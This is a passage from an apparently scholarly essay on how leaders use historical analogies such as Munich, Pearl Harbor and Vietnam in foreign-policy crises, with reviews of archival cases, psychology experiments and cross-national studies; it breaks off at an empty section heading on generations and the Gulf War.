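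The tapes also show that Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, began the crisis as a hawk. On 16 October he favoured invading Cuba and wondered aloud about a pretext, suggesting that they "sink the Maine again or something". He came round to the moral argument, that the president must not become another Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, after others had made it. In the well-known version told in memoirs of the crisis, he makes that argument from the start.

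Kennedy and his advisers used other precedents as well. General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief, told the president that a blockade was almost as bad as appeasement at Munich. The remark was pointed, because Kennedy's father had supported appeasement as ambassador in London. Kennedy worried that the Soviet Union would move on Berlin while the West was busy with Cuba, as it had crushed Hungary during the Suez crisis. In his broadcast of 22 October, he cited the 1930s to explain why the missiles had to be removed.

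Tierney concludes that the Pearl Harbor comparison was sufficient to rule out an attack without warning, though he counts only about a dozen mentions of it in a week. "Sufficient" is probably too strong, because Kennedy gave a military reason along with the comparison, and nobody can say what he would have done with only one of them. On 21 October the general who would have commanded the strike told him that it would probably miss some of the missiles. The next day Kennedy explained that he had dropped the idea because it would have had the drawbacks of Pearl Harbor without finishing the job.

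The comparison between an American air strike on Cuba and Pearl Harbor was not very good. Khrushchev and Castro thought an American attack quite likely, and the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs only the year before, whereas Pearl Harbor shocked the Americans. The analogy still helped by giving officials a reason to oppose an air strike. Soviet officers disclosed thirty years later that their forces in Cuba, over 40,000 men, had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which Washington had not known. An air strike followed by an invasion could have started a nuclear war. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May open *Thinking in Time* (1986), their book on how officials use history, with the missile crisis as a success.

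### The *Pueblo*, the *Mayaguez* and the hostages in Tehran

In January 1968 North Korea seized the *Pueblo*, an American spy ship, and held 82 of its crew for eleven months. On 12 May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized an American merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. At a meeting of President Gerald Ford's National Security Council that day, Vice President Nelson Rockefeller said he remembered the *Pueblo* and wanted a strong response soon. Ford's advisers were determined to stop the Cambodians from taking the crew to the mainland, where they might be held for a year. On 15 May marines attacked an island where they expected to find the sailors. The crew were elsewhere, and the Cambodians were already sending them back. Forty-one American servicemen died in the operation.

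North Korea had an established government that knew exactly what it had captured, whereas the Khmer Rouge had held the Cambodian capital for less than a month and had poor control over their own units. Cambodian forces had set a closer precedent a few days earlier, when they stopped a Panamanian freighter and let it go. NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the American military's National Defense University, recommends the episode to students because Ford's advisers used historical analogy so poorly. Ford could answer that he got the crew back in three days and could not have known that the Cambodians were about to release them.

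The *Mayaguez* then became a precedent itself. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and Iran held 52 of the hostages for 444 days. David Houghton studied how President Jimmy Carter's government responded, using memoirs and his own interviews with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski and two other officials. In *The Role of Analogical Reasoning in Novel Foreign-Policy Situations* (1996), he points out that many participants thought the crisis had no precedent. They still drew on a wide range of past events to understand it and propose solutions.

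Vance wanted to negotiate and wait. He cited the *Pueblo*, whose crew had come home alive, and he knew the case well because Johnson had sent him to Seoul to calm the South Koreans. Those who favoured a rescue could point to Entebbe in Uganda, where Israeli commandos had freed about a hundred hostages from an airport in July 1976. Brzezinski had been visiting Israel that week and had asked his hosts why they did not attempt a rescue. But the Israelis could land beside the building they meant to storm, while the hostages in Tehran were in a city of several million people, hundreds of miles from the sea. The American planners understood this and devised a much more complicated operation, with a refuelling stop in the desert. On 24 April 1980 too few helicopters reached that stop in working order, the commander called the mission off, and eight men died when a helicopter hit a transport plane.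 Vance, who had opposed the raid, resigned. The hostages came home in January 1981 after negotiations, as the *Pueblo*'s crew had.

Houghton argues that recent and vivid events come to mind most easily, and that officials remembered the *Mayaguez* as a success and the *Pueblo* as a long humiliation. A Middle East Quarterly review of his later book, *US Foreign Policy and the Iran Hostage Crisis* (2006), objects that he never explains why an operation in which so many people died would appeal to a president who disliked using force. In the 1980s, the political scientist Steve Smith offered a rival account, in which officials took the positions one would expect from their jobs. Vance ran the State Department, which handles negotiations, and the secretary of defence supported the raid. If Smith is right, each man may have picked the precedent that suited his office. Carter had no department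 to defend, but by April the talks had failed and an election was approaching.

The students also reasoned from history. In 1953 American and British intelligence had organised a coup that restored the shah to power, and in October 1979 Carter admitted the exiled shah to the United States for medical treatment. Houghton argues in *Explaining the origins of the Iran hostage crisis* (2006) that fear of "another 1953" was especially important in their decision to take the embassy. The reviewer in Middle East Quarterly finds this more convincing than his account of the Americans. The students were right about what happened in 1953, but Carter was not planning another coup.

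### A virus and a brigade

Neustadt and May also studied cases other than wars. In early 1976 a form of swine influenza infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. Scientists believed it was related to the 1918 virus, which had killed more than half a million Americans. In March Ford announced a programme to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated between October and December. No epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing illness, in roughly one recipient in 100,000.

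Ford's advisers had milder precedents in the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, which had also arrived before there was enough vaccine. The memory of 1918 showed how bad an epidemic could be but not how likely one was, and the experts were reluctant to estimate the probability. Even a one in fifty chance of another 1918 would have justified making the vaccine. Ford could then have stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread beyond the base. Instead, he decided to make the vaccine and begin mass injections without setting a date to reconsider.

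In the summer of 1979, American intelligence identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. This alarmed anyone who remembered the 1962 missile crisis, and senators who had been ready to consider SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, turned against it. The brigade had been there since that crisis, when Kennedy let some Soviet ground troops stay, but the main participants in 1979 had forgotten this. According to a New York Review of Books discussion of Neustadt and May's account, any of them could have avoided the affair by asking when the brigade had arrived.

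### Munich and Vietnam in later interventions

People who fear another Munich worry that avoiding a war now will lead to a worse one later, while those who fear another Vietnam worry about joining a war their country didn't need to fight. A government can reduce one risk only by accepting more of the other, so the two analogies lead to opposite policies whenever it is unclear how dangerous an adversary is.

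Record writes that the Munich analogy applies only when the aggressor intends to keep expanding and has something like the strength of a great power. In his view, Ho Chi Minh's North Vietnam met neither condition, since it was small and poor and had no ambitions beyond Indochina. He also reports that in 1954 Dwight Eisenhower, seeking help for the French in Vietnam, wrote to Winston Churchill that their countries had failed to stop Hirohito, Mussolini and Hitler in time. Eisenhower still kept American forces out. Congress, the public and the allies did not support intervention, and his army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, argued that only a massive ground war could succeed.

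According to Record, memories of Vietnam after 1975 affected how presidents used force more than whether they used it. Presidents still intervened in Lebanon, Grenada, Panama and elsewhere, but they were quicker to leave when things went badly. The generals changed more than the presidents did, and the army moved many of its support units into the reserves so that no president could again fight a large war without calling up civilians. In a 1984 speech, Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's secretary of defence, announced six tests for sending troops into combat, including a vital interest, clear objectives, an intention to win and reasonable assurance of public support. Colin Powell, who had served in Vietnam and helped draft the speech, later became chairman of the Joint Chiefs and also insisted on overwhelming force.

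The lessons of Munich and Vietnam worked together in the Gulf in 1990–91. On 31 December 1990 Bush wrote to his children asking how many lives might have been saved if force had replaced appeasement earlier (quoted in Inboden 2013). Because the letter was private, it is good evidence of his conviction. It is weaker evidence of how he reached it, because he had already doubled the American force and obtained a United Nations deadline. He also promised the public that this would not be another Vietnam. He called up 231,000 reservists, limited his aim to expelling Iraq from Kuwait, and stopped after a ground campaign of a hundred hours. Record finds the 1930s analogy "not altogether misplaced". Iraq was no great power, but it was far stronger than its neighbours and could have threatened Saudi oil. Munich was a reason to act, Vietnam shaped a careful plan, and the war achieved its stated aim.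 Record also suggests that Saddam Hussein survived partly because the generals wanted a quick finish with few casualties.

Vietnam was a less helpful guide to smaller interventions. In Bosnia in 1995 the Pentagon agreed to send peacekeepers only with a one-year limit and no duty to arrest war criminals. Record's *Making War, Thinking History* (2002) later extended his study to Kosovo, where Serbian forces were attacking Albanian separatists and villagers in 1998. When an aide suggested softer language at a meeting of foreign ministers, Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, asked him whether he thought they were in Munich. She was born in Prague, and her family had fled the German occupation. On 23 March 1999 President Bill Clinton asked an audience what would have happened if people had listened to Churchill and stood up to Hitler earlier. The next day NATO began bombing, and Clinton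 said he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo.

Serbia was much too weak to be another Germany, so the comparison fails Record's test as a strategic analogy, though it makes more sense as a moral one about standing by while a government attacks its own people. The plan was probably based on Bosnia, where NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs for about two weeks in 1995 and a peace agreement had followed. Many officials therefore expected Slobodan Milošević, the Serbian leader, to give in within days. They paid too little attention to the Croatian and Bosnian armies, which had been taking territory at the time of the 1995 bombing. Milošević held out for 78 days, during which his forces drove more than 800,000 Albanians out of Kosovo. NATO still got its terms, without losing anyone in combat.

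### Ukraine since 2022

Politicians were invoking Munich before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine began. In February 2022 Ben Wallace, the British defence secretary, spoke of "a whiff of Munich" in the diplomacy. President Joe Biden's best-documented comparison was with the Cuban missile crisis. On 6 October 2022, while Russia was losing ground and Vladimir Putin was hinting at using nuclear weapons, Biden told Democratic donors that the world had not faced the prospect of Armageddon since that crisis. He was trying to work out what Putin's way out might be, he said, according to the White House transcript.

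Biden's policy fits the comparison with the Cuban missile crisis. The United States armed Ukraine but refused to enforce a no-fly zone, sent no troops, and withheld longer-range missiles until 2023. But Biden had ruled out direct combat with Russia by March 2022 because he said it would mean a third world war, and a president can fear nuclear weapons without thinking of a precedent. Cuba may have given him the idea of leaving Putin a way to retreat, as Kennedy had done for Khrushchev by promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon. Critics reply that it never would have, and that the delay harmed Ukrainians. Historians will need the minutes of the American meetings, and probably the Russian ones, to judge either claim.

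Zelikow (2024), in *Confronting Another Axis?*, draws a more modest lesson for officials dealing with Russia and its partners. He concludes from the Axis powers and the early alliance between Moscow and Beijing that adversaries miscalculate and change their minds, and that outsiders have trouble seeing the divisions within a hostile government. That is a reason to distrust confident predictions, including those based on an analogy.

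### Why leaders pick the precedents they do

The standard account is *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) by the political scientist Robert Jervis. He argues that people learn most from events they saw at first hand, early in their adult lives, that had large consequences for them and their country. Kennedy was 24 at the time of Pearl Harbor and Bush was 17. Powell made it his aim in life to prevent another Vietnam. Truman fits less well, since he was 54 when Chamberlain went to Munich and the war of his early adulthood was the First World War. The theory also doesn't predict which formative event a person will use. LeMay and Ball had both lived through Munich and Pearl Harbor, but they took opposite sides in the same week.

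Jervis also thought that people notice what happened in an earlier case more than why it happened, which is how a success can mislead. In 1954 the CIA overthrew the government of Guatemala with a few hundred exiles, and seven years later it used many of the same people and methods at the Bay of Pigs. The Guatemalan president had fallen because his army abandoned him, but Castro had replaced the old Cuban army with his own, which captured most of the invaders within three days. Officials who remembered the *Mayaguez* or the bombing of Bosnia made a similar mistake, crediting force with a result that also had other causes.

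Such errors are easier to prove than the one May complained of most, seizing the first analogy that comes to mind. Minutes record only the order in which people spoke, so they can't show which analogy an official thought of first. An official who mentions only one precedent may have considered several before the meeting.

### How scholars chose these cases

Nearly all this evidence concerns the United States, which opens its archives and whose politicians like to talk about history. Scholars have also preferred to study disasters. Kirkus Reviews' *THINKING IN TIME* describes Neustadt and May's course as resting on "a few successes and a bundle of 'horror stories.'" Such a list cannot show that analogies cause failure. If officials relied on an analogy in 80 of 100 failed decisions and also in 80 of 100 successful ones, decisions made with analogies would have failed no more often than those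 made without them. Researchers would need both figures, and nobody has counted how often decisions made with analogies went well.

Hindsight distorts the individual cases as well. If the Fort Dix virus had spread, Ford's programme would be a famous example of learning from 1918. The mission in the Iranian desert would at least have continued if one more helicopter had worked, and writers might now cite Entebbe as a useful model.

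In 1961, communist forces were advancing in Laos. The Joint Chiefs, who had hated the limited war in Korea, wanted to send at least 60,000 troops or none, and were prepared to use nuclear weapons if China intervened. Kennedy settled for a show of force in Thailand and a negotiated agreement. Record considers this decision a success, although North Vietnam kept sending men and supplies through Laos into the South.

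## Experiments on how people use historical comparisons

Experimenters can describe the same crisis to two groups of people and remind each group of a different war. This helps them get closer to answering the kind of question we cannot answer from the Vietnam documents, such as what Johnson would have decided if nobody around him had remembered Korea.

### Boxcars and small boats

Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, tested whether irrelevant reminders of a past war affect policy recommendations. In the study, 42 political science undergraduates read about an invented crisis in which an aggressive dictatorship threatened a small democracy, and recommended what the United States should do. The versions differed in details that had no bearing on the right answer. In one, refugees fled in boxcars and American officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another,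 refugees fled in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall. Students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended more forceful action than those whose version recalled Vietnam. According to Ghilani and colleagues, this happened even though the students did not explicitly see a similarity between the crisis and the earlier war.

Gilovich found the same effect in people judging subjects they knew well. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a player's description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

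Many experiments show that analogies influence people, but this one also shows them making a mistake, because a building's name is no reason to favour intervention. Its weakness is that it divided only 42 students among the versions. A sample that small can reliably detect only a very large effect, and small studies that do find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

### Why surface features bring events to mind

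Gilovich put the reminders into the text himself, but psychologists have also studied which past cases people recall unprompted. In an experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980), students read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would harm healthy tissue at full strength. The doctor can use the general's method and aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most students missed this solution until the experimenter hinted that the story might help, and then most of them found it. They could use the analogy but had not thought of it, because fortresses and tumours look nothing alike.

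Critics thought earlier experiments were an artificial test of memory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar (2000) found that people produced many more analogies when they were trying to make a persuasive argument, which is closer to what politicians do. But those people may have made up a comparison to suit the argument instead of remembering one. Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino (2015) avoided this problem by using popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. They asked participants to write a persuasive analogy about a new situation with the same underlying structure as one of the films. Seventy per cent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when it didn't.

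People sometimes notice a structural parallel between cases that don't look alike, but much less often than when they do. Experts notice such parallels more easily in their own field. Ford's advisers still immediately compared the *Mayaguez* to the *Pueblo*, another American ship that Asian communists had captured, as this research would lead one to expect.

People are better at comparing two events once they have both in front of them. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, conclude from earlier experiments that people then pay more attention to causes and can set aside superficial similarities. The news had already supplied the comparisons before the Gulf War, so Spellman and Holyoak could study how people matched the parts of the events being compared.

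### Casting the Gulf War

On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the bombing of Iraq began, 122 students in a psychology course at the University of California, Los Angeles, did a short exercise. They had to suppose that someone had said "Hussein is analogous to Hitler" and, whether or not they agreed, name the best match in the Second World War for Iraq, the United States, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and George Bush.

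Spellman and Holyoak were testing a computer model of how people match two situations. It assumes three constraints:

- **Isomorphism.** Each element should have a single counterpart, and the relations should match along with the things they connect. If Iraq's attack on Kuwait corresponds to Germany's attack on Poland, then Iraq has to be Germany and Kuwait has to be Poland.
- **Semantic similarity.** People prefer to match things that mean much the same, so the United States of 1991 is drawn towards the United States of the 1940s.
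- **Pragmatic centrality.** People give priority to matches that they already assume or that matter most for their purpose. In this exercise, Saddam as Hitler was fixed from the start.

The model treats these as pressures that can conflict, and searches for the set of matches that best satisfies them overall. They conflicted in the Gulf case. Bush had led the early opposition to Saddam, which made him like Churchill and his country like Britain. But the United States was also the country Roosevelt had led, and it was supplying most of the arms, as it had under him.

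For the main analysis, Spellman and Holyoak used the 42 students who matched Iraq with Germany, gave some match for Kuwait, and cast Bush and the United States in one of the expected roles:

| | United States as the wartime United States | United States as Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bush as Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush as Churchill | 6 | 13 |

Thirty-four of the 42 students matched the leader and his country to another leader and that leader's own country. Their match for the United States also affected their match for Saudi Arabia. Among students who had matched the United States to itself, half of those who gave a match for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. Among those who had matched the United States to Britain, none chose Britain again for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France.

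One analogy can have two coherent readings, because each match makes the others more likely. Spellman and Holyoak compare this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that people see in one of two orientations but never halfway between them. The two readings could suggest different policies. Someone who casts the United States as Britain may conclude that it must fight before the aggressor grows stronger. Someone who casts it as Roosevelt's America, which sent weapons to Britain and entered the war only after Japan attacked it, could argue for arming Iraq's neighbours first.

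Spellman and Holyoak also write that it would be no great exaggeration to say that the United States went to war over an analogy. Their exercise cannot support that claim, because they told the students to take the comparison for granted. They also left out the 39 students, of 122, who gave no counterpart for Bush, even though the comparison with Hitler was widely reported that week. People who accept that Saddam is another Hitler may be reacting to the name without having worked out who everyone else corresponds to.

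### Versailles, Munich and the Iran nuclear deal

Ghilani and colleagues tested whether a lesson from the past changes what people expect to happen in a real, ongoing dispute. They ran their first study in March 2015, while the United States and other powers were negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. In it, 132 psychology students, mostly Belgian, each read a text that blamed the Second World War on either Versailles or Munich. Then, in what looked like a separate study, they read a fake newspaper article that described American policy towards Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory. The researchers did not point out any connection between the two texts.

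The students then divided 100 percentage points among three possible outcomes: Iran would keep to international terms and produce civilian energy, continue enriching uranium for weapons, or abandon its nuclear programme. Subtracting the points for weapons from the points for civilian energy gives a score between −100 and 100. If people apply the historical lesson to Iran, students who read about Munich should be more pessimistic about the conciliatory policy, and those who read about Versailles should be more pessimistic about the tough one.

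As predicted, the Versailles readers averaged about 8 when American policy was conciliatory and −12 when it was uncompromising. The Munich readers gave similar scores in both cases (−12 and −8), and the overall pattern could have been due to chance. In a further exploratory analysis, the researchers found a clear effect among students who said they knew little about the news and about Iran's programme, but none among the better informed.

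Researchers who search their data after a disappointing result will often find some pattern, so Ghilani and colleagues registered a prediction in advance and repeated the study in August 2016 with 392 British adults. As before, there was no overall effect, and the result depended on how much people knew. But the effect among the less informed was too small to be statistically significant by itself, and the better informed leaned the opposite way from the lesson. On average, people who had just read about the failure of appeasement were slightly more hopeful about a conciliatory policy than about a tough one.

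Versailles and Munich differ in many ways besides their lessons, so the third study used the same past event for everyone. The 361 participants, mostly Belgian and French, read about Italy's part in the coalition against the Islamic State and about the US strikes of August 1998 on al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and a factory in Sudan. One version claimed that the strikes had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the other that they had prevented something worse. According to the researchers' analysis, people who read that the strikes had backfired expected less success from the Italian mission. However, the paper's table of raw averages shows the opposite, perhaps because its column headings are swapped. Another researcher should check this result against the online data before anyone relies on it. Which version people read made no difference to how likely they thought a terrorist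 attack in Italy was.

In the fourth study, 397 participants read about Kosovo's 1991 referendum, described either as the main trigger of the later violence or as a minor cause. Which description they read made no difference to their forecasts for Catalonia after its independence referendum of October 2017. The researchers suggest that both texts may have had the same influence, since each connected a referendum with a war.

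Ghilani and colleagues then pooled the four studies, 1,282 people in all. They report the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how much individuals vary. Negative numbers mean that forecasts moved in the direction of the lesson. Converted to *d*, the results look like this:

| Study | Everyone | People who knew less | People who knew more |
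|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, Belgian students | −0.26 | −0.68 | 0.04 |
| Iran, British adults | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| Islamic State | −0.28 | −0.45 | −0.10 |
| Catalonia | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pooled | −0.08 | −0.24 | 0.06 |

"Less" and "more" here mean one standard deviation below and above the average for self-reported knowledge.

Individual forecasts about Iran had a standard deviation of around 40 points on a 200-point scale, so a *d* of 0.08 is a shift of about three points. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had read the gloomier lesson would give the gloomier forecast about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. A *d* of 0.24 is a shift of about ten points, which would raise that figure to about 57 times in 100.

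The pooled effect across all participants is so small that it may be zero. A study would need nearly 5,000 participants to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. There is stronger evidence for an effect among less-informed participants, but it also becomes uncertain if the true effect is allowed to vary between studies. This effect appeared only when participants divided 100 points among the outcomes. The lesson did not change the British participants' ratings of how inevitable or foreseeable an Iranian bomb was.

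In the Islamic State study, people who saw little resemblance between the 1998 strikes and the Italian mission shifted their forecasts about as much as people who saw a strong one. If this finding holds up, a bad analogy may be hard to correct, because people can reject a comparison and still let it affect their expectations. That would help explain why Ball's careful list of differences between Korea and Vietnam had so little effect, though his colleagues had other reasons to ignore him.

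The experiment cannot show which lesson would have given the better forecast. Iran mostly kept to the limits until the United States left the agreement in May 2018, and began to exceed them in 2019. Someone who believes the Versailles lesson will say that harshness ruined a working deal, but someone who prefers the Munich lesson can reply that Iran had only been waiting for a chance to break it.

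### When a leader cites history

In politics, people usually encounter an analogy in someone's argument. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three survey experiments between April 2023 and June 2024 with 4,444 Americans, recruited online to resemble the adult population. Respondents read about a crisis in 2030 and the president's decision, which was the same for everyone, but only some read a justification based on a past event.

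In the main scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. In the version with an analogy, he cites Munich. Other respondents read about a Chinese military base in Panama and a blockade modelled on the one around Cuba in 1962, or about an intervention to protect Myanmar's Rohingya minority, which the president compared with Bosnia. On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. The effect was similar among Democrats and Republicans, and among hawks and doves.

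That is a bigger effect than Ghilani and colleagues found, but the test was also easier because the president in the comparison group gave no reason for his decision. People may think better of a leader who gives almost any sensible reason. To address this, Blair and colleagues added two more versions of the Taiwan scenario to their third survey. In one, the president said he had a gut feeling that China wanted to expand and would take more land if it got Taiwan. In the other, he attributed the same judgement to experts in the State and Defense Departments. The Munich analogy persuaded more people than the gut feeling did, but no more than the experts' judgement did.

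All three presidents made the prediction that people usually draw from Munich. The experts' version worked about as well without mentioning the 1930s, so most of the analogy's effect probably came from its being a respectable reason. Analogies also raised favourable views of the president's competence, intelligence and knowledge of history by 14.2 points, almost twice as much as they raised confidence that the policy would succeed. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that appeals to experts work through similar mechanisms.

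In a scenario about Iran's nuclear programme, the president ordered limited air strikes and cited either Vietnam or the American war in the Philippines to explain why he would not overthrow the government. Neither comparison had a significant effect. Blair and colleagues think this is because both wars were arguments against overthrowing the government, which he had ruled out, and gave little reason to support the air strikes.

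The war in Ukraine was a harder test than an invented crisis in 2030 because people already had opinions about it. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky spoke to foreign audiences about events from each country's past. In *Your Past is my Present*, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) showed excerpts from these speeches to people in four of the countries. The British excerpts recalled the Second World War, the American ones Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September, and the German and Israeli ones the Holocaust. In all four countries the excerpts stirred emotions that suited their content, but they increased support for helping Ukraine only in Israel.

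Menon and colleagues note that people in Israel thought their country was doing too little. Britain, the United States and Germany were already sending weapons, while Israel had refused to. Perhaps Zelensky could change minds only where the government was still clearly doing less than people thought it should. In any case, people who found a comparison compelling did not usually support a different policy as a result.

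Experimenters have also tried to use analogies to encourage compromise. Shulman and colleagues (2025) told participants about an earlier conflict that had led to a peace process, to see whether this would affect their views of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. It changed some of their beliefs but did not consistently increase support for conciliatory policies. Announcing the comparison at the start was ineffective, and describing the earlier conflict without mentioning the present one worked better. Gilovich's students hadn't noticed a comparison either. People who expect an analogy may argue with it, especially if they already hold strong views on the conflict.

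### Students, survey panels and officials

Except for Gilovich's coaches and sportswriters, the participants in these experiments were students or members of the public. Blair and colleagues expect officials to respond similarly, and cite the political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022), who found that experimental effects on the public tend to recur in samples of political elites. That is a fair reason to take the surveys seriously, but their respondents judged a president's decision from a few paragraphs, which is a different task from making the decision.

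If knowledge protects people, as the Iran studies suggest, officials should be harder to sway than students. Rusk and McNamara, for example, had read about Vietnam every day for four years. Research on political elites also suggests that experienced officials bargain more skilfully than students, though they tend to be overconfident. But officials in a crisis often lack the knowledge they need. Ford's advisers knew a great deal about the American forces near Cambodia but very little about why the Khmer Rouge had taken the ship, and they turned to the *Pueblo* to explain the seizure.

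Participants in experiments also get much less exposure to a historical comparison than officials do. A participant reads a page about Munich and answers questions a few minutes later, whereas Lodge and Rusk had remembered Munich since 1938 and had heard their colleagues repeat the comparison for months. Higher stakes might make officials think harder about whether a comparison fits, but they also make it more damaging to admit a mistake. It is hard to tell from the experiments whether a comparison would influence officials more or less than it influences participants.

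Historians claim larger effects than the experiments have found. Tierney thinks the Pearl Harbor analogy was enough to rule out a surprise attack on Cuba, and Khong argues that the Korea analogy led officials to one of several available options. Nobody would predict effects that large from a three-point shift in a forecast. Part of the difference may arise because historians choose to write about decisions in which the participants talked a lot about the past. The laboratory results make it less likely that a passing mention of Munich ever changed a president's mind, but they provide little evidence about the effect of a belief he had held for twenty years.

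Randomly assigned reminders changed the advice that Gilovich's students gave, so a comparison can affect a judgement, at least in a laboratory. But the American surveys show why a leader would decide first and look for a precedent afterwards, as sceptics say leaders do. A president who has already decided what to do about Taiwan gains some public confidence and looks more competent by citing Munich.

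Researchers could make experiments more like the decisions documented in archives by running crisis exercises with serving or retired officials and varying which precedent appears in the briefing papers. The officials could argue for a day or two while the researchers recorded whether anyone challenged the precedent and which options the group dropped.

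## Counts across many states, crises and debates

A researcher who starts from a list of states, crises or votes can include cases where officials had a precedent available but did not follow it. In November 1956, for example, Soviet troops crushed a revolt in Hungary. Anyone applying the lesson of Munich would have resisted. President Eisenhower had invoked the 1930s over Vietnam two years earlier, but he sent no troops to Hungary. A historian of Munich's influence might leave Hungary out, but a count of all Soviet interventions has to include it. However, the researcher reduces each case to a few numbers and seldom knows what anyone was thinking.

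### Small states after two world wars

Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, studied whether small states in the twentieth century allied with a great power or stayed neutral in peacetime. He thinks governments learn mainly from enormous events such as world wars, and draw simple lessons about which policies work. He therefore expects a country that stayed neutral in the last world war and escaped the fighting to choose neutrality again, and one that was invaded despite its neutrality to look for an ally.

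Reiter counted neutrality as a failure if the country was invaded, since countries choose neutrality to keep out of wars. To judge whether an alliance had failed, he used population to weigh a country's wartime losses against its gains in the peace settlement, a measure he admits is crude. He assumed that the lessons of each world war replaced those of earlier wars. A country's policy changes little from one year to the next, so he sampled the record at intervals to avoid counting one decision many times.

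Five European countries illustrate the rule:

| Country | 1914–18 | Between the wars | 1939–45 | From 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Neutral; Germany invaded | Allied with France from 1920, neutral from 1936 | Neutral; Germany invaded | NATO |
| Netherlands | Neutral; escaped the war | Neutral | Neutral; Germany invaded | NATO |
| Norway | Neutral; escaped the war | Neutral | Neutral; Germany invaded | NATO |
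| Sweden | Neutral; escaped the war | Neutral | Neutral; escaped the war | Outside NATO until 2024 |
| Switzerland | Neutral; escaped the war | Neutral | Neutral; escaped the war | Neutral |

Belgium was an exception to the rule in 1936, when it gave up its French alliance. Reiter attributes this mainly to domestic politics and counts it as a failure of his theory.

Reiter tested the theory against the political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory. Walt predicts that states look for allies when a strong, nearby and apparently aggressive power threatens them. Reiter found that a small state's experience in the last war was a very powerful predictor of its choice. The level of threat had only a marginal effect, possibly in the opposite direction to the one Walt predicts.

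In his 1996 book *Crucible of Beliefs*, published after the article, Reiter claims that leaders ignore the level of threat and concentrate on avoiding past mistakes and repeating past successes. The article's own tests give Walt more support than this claim does. Adding seven other variables to Reiter's two measures of wartime experience gave a likelihood-ratio statistic of 14.8. This statistic measures how much better the larger model fits the data. Chance alone would produce a value above about 14.1 only one time in twenty, so the added variables probably explained something.

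One of the two measures of experience covered the country's own war, and the other covered what had happened to small states in general. As Reiter points out, a government that wanted to know whether neutrality works would do better to look at all the neutrals, because its own luck may have been unusual. But it was a country's own experience that predicted its policy so well, which suggests that governments mostly generalised from one case instead of reasoning from a reference class.

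This result is evidence against the view that leaders only use history to justify themselves. Germany had invaded the Netherlands in 1940, whatever the Dutch government chose to say about it when joining NATO nine years later. However, Reiter did not observe anyone's reasoning, and a third factor, such as geography, could explain both the invasion and the alliance. Germany attacked the Low Countries because they lay on the way to France, and after the war they lay between the Soviet army and the Atlantic. Reiter included geography in his analysis, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Other scholars argue that states were more willing to ally after 1945 because the distribution of power had changed. Reiter replies that wartime experience also explains which states allied.

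Sweden's later history fits Walt's theory better. The country stayed outside alliances throughout the Cold War, then applied to join NATO within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nobody had attacked Sweden, and neutrality had served it well in both world wars.

### The same opponents again

When a government faces the same rival again, their last crisis is a recent and obviously relevant precedent. Leng (1983), in *When Will They Ever Learn?*, followed six pairs of states with roughly equal military strength through three successive crises each, 18 in all. He expected a government that had succeeded to bargain the same way next time, and one that had failed to become more coercive. He found a significant shift towards coercion after failures. Leng (1988), in *Crisis Learning Games*, then used game theory to show why this response is likely to have consequences that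 neither side wants.

The sample is small. The first crisis in each series has no predecessor, so only 12 of the 18 crises can show a change. The two sides in a crisis also react to each other, so their behaviour doesn't provide two independent tests. And a state that lost might be tougher the next time for other reasons: it may have rearmed, or voters or generals may have replaced the leader who backed down.

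In Leng's explanation, the lesson looks rather predetermined. He argues that leaders interpret the outcome of their last crisis according to realpolitik, a view of politics in which showing power and resolve matters most. A leader who holds that view and loses a crisis will conclude that he was too soft, whether he had made concessions or threats. He learns from the crisis that his policy failed, but he already believed in toughness.

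In *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, Leng later examined three rivalries more closely: the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. These rivals went through twelve major crises and seven wars in the 25 years after the Second World War. He concluded that the lessons their leaders drew usually led to tactics that increased hostility and made war more likely. Past success can also mislead leaders. In February 1960 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, moved troops into Sinai. Israel mobilised quietly, and the crisis passed. Nasser moved troops into Sinai again in May 1967, this time publicly, and Israel attacked on 5 June.

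### Generations and the Gulf War

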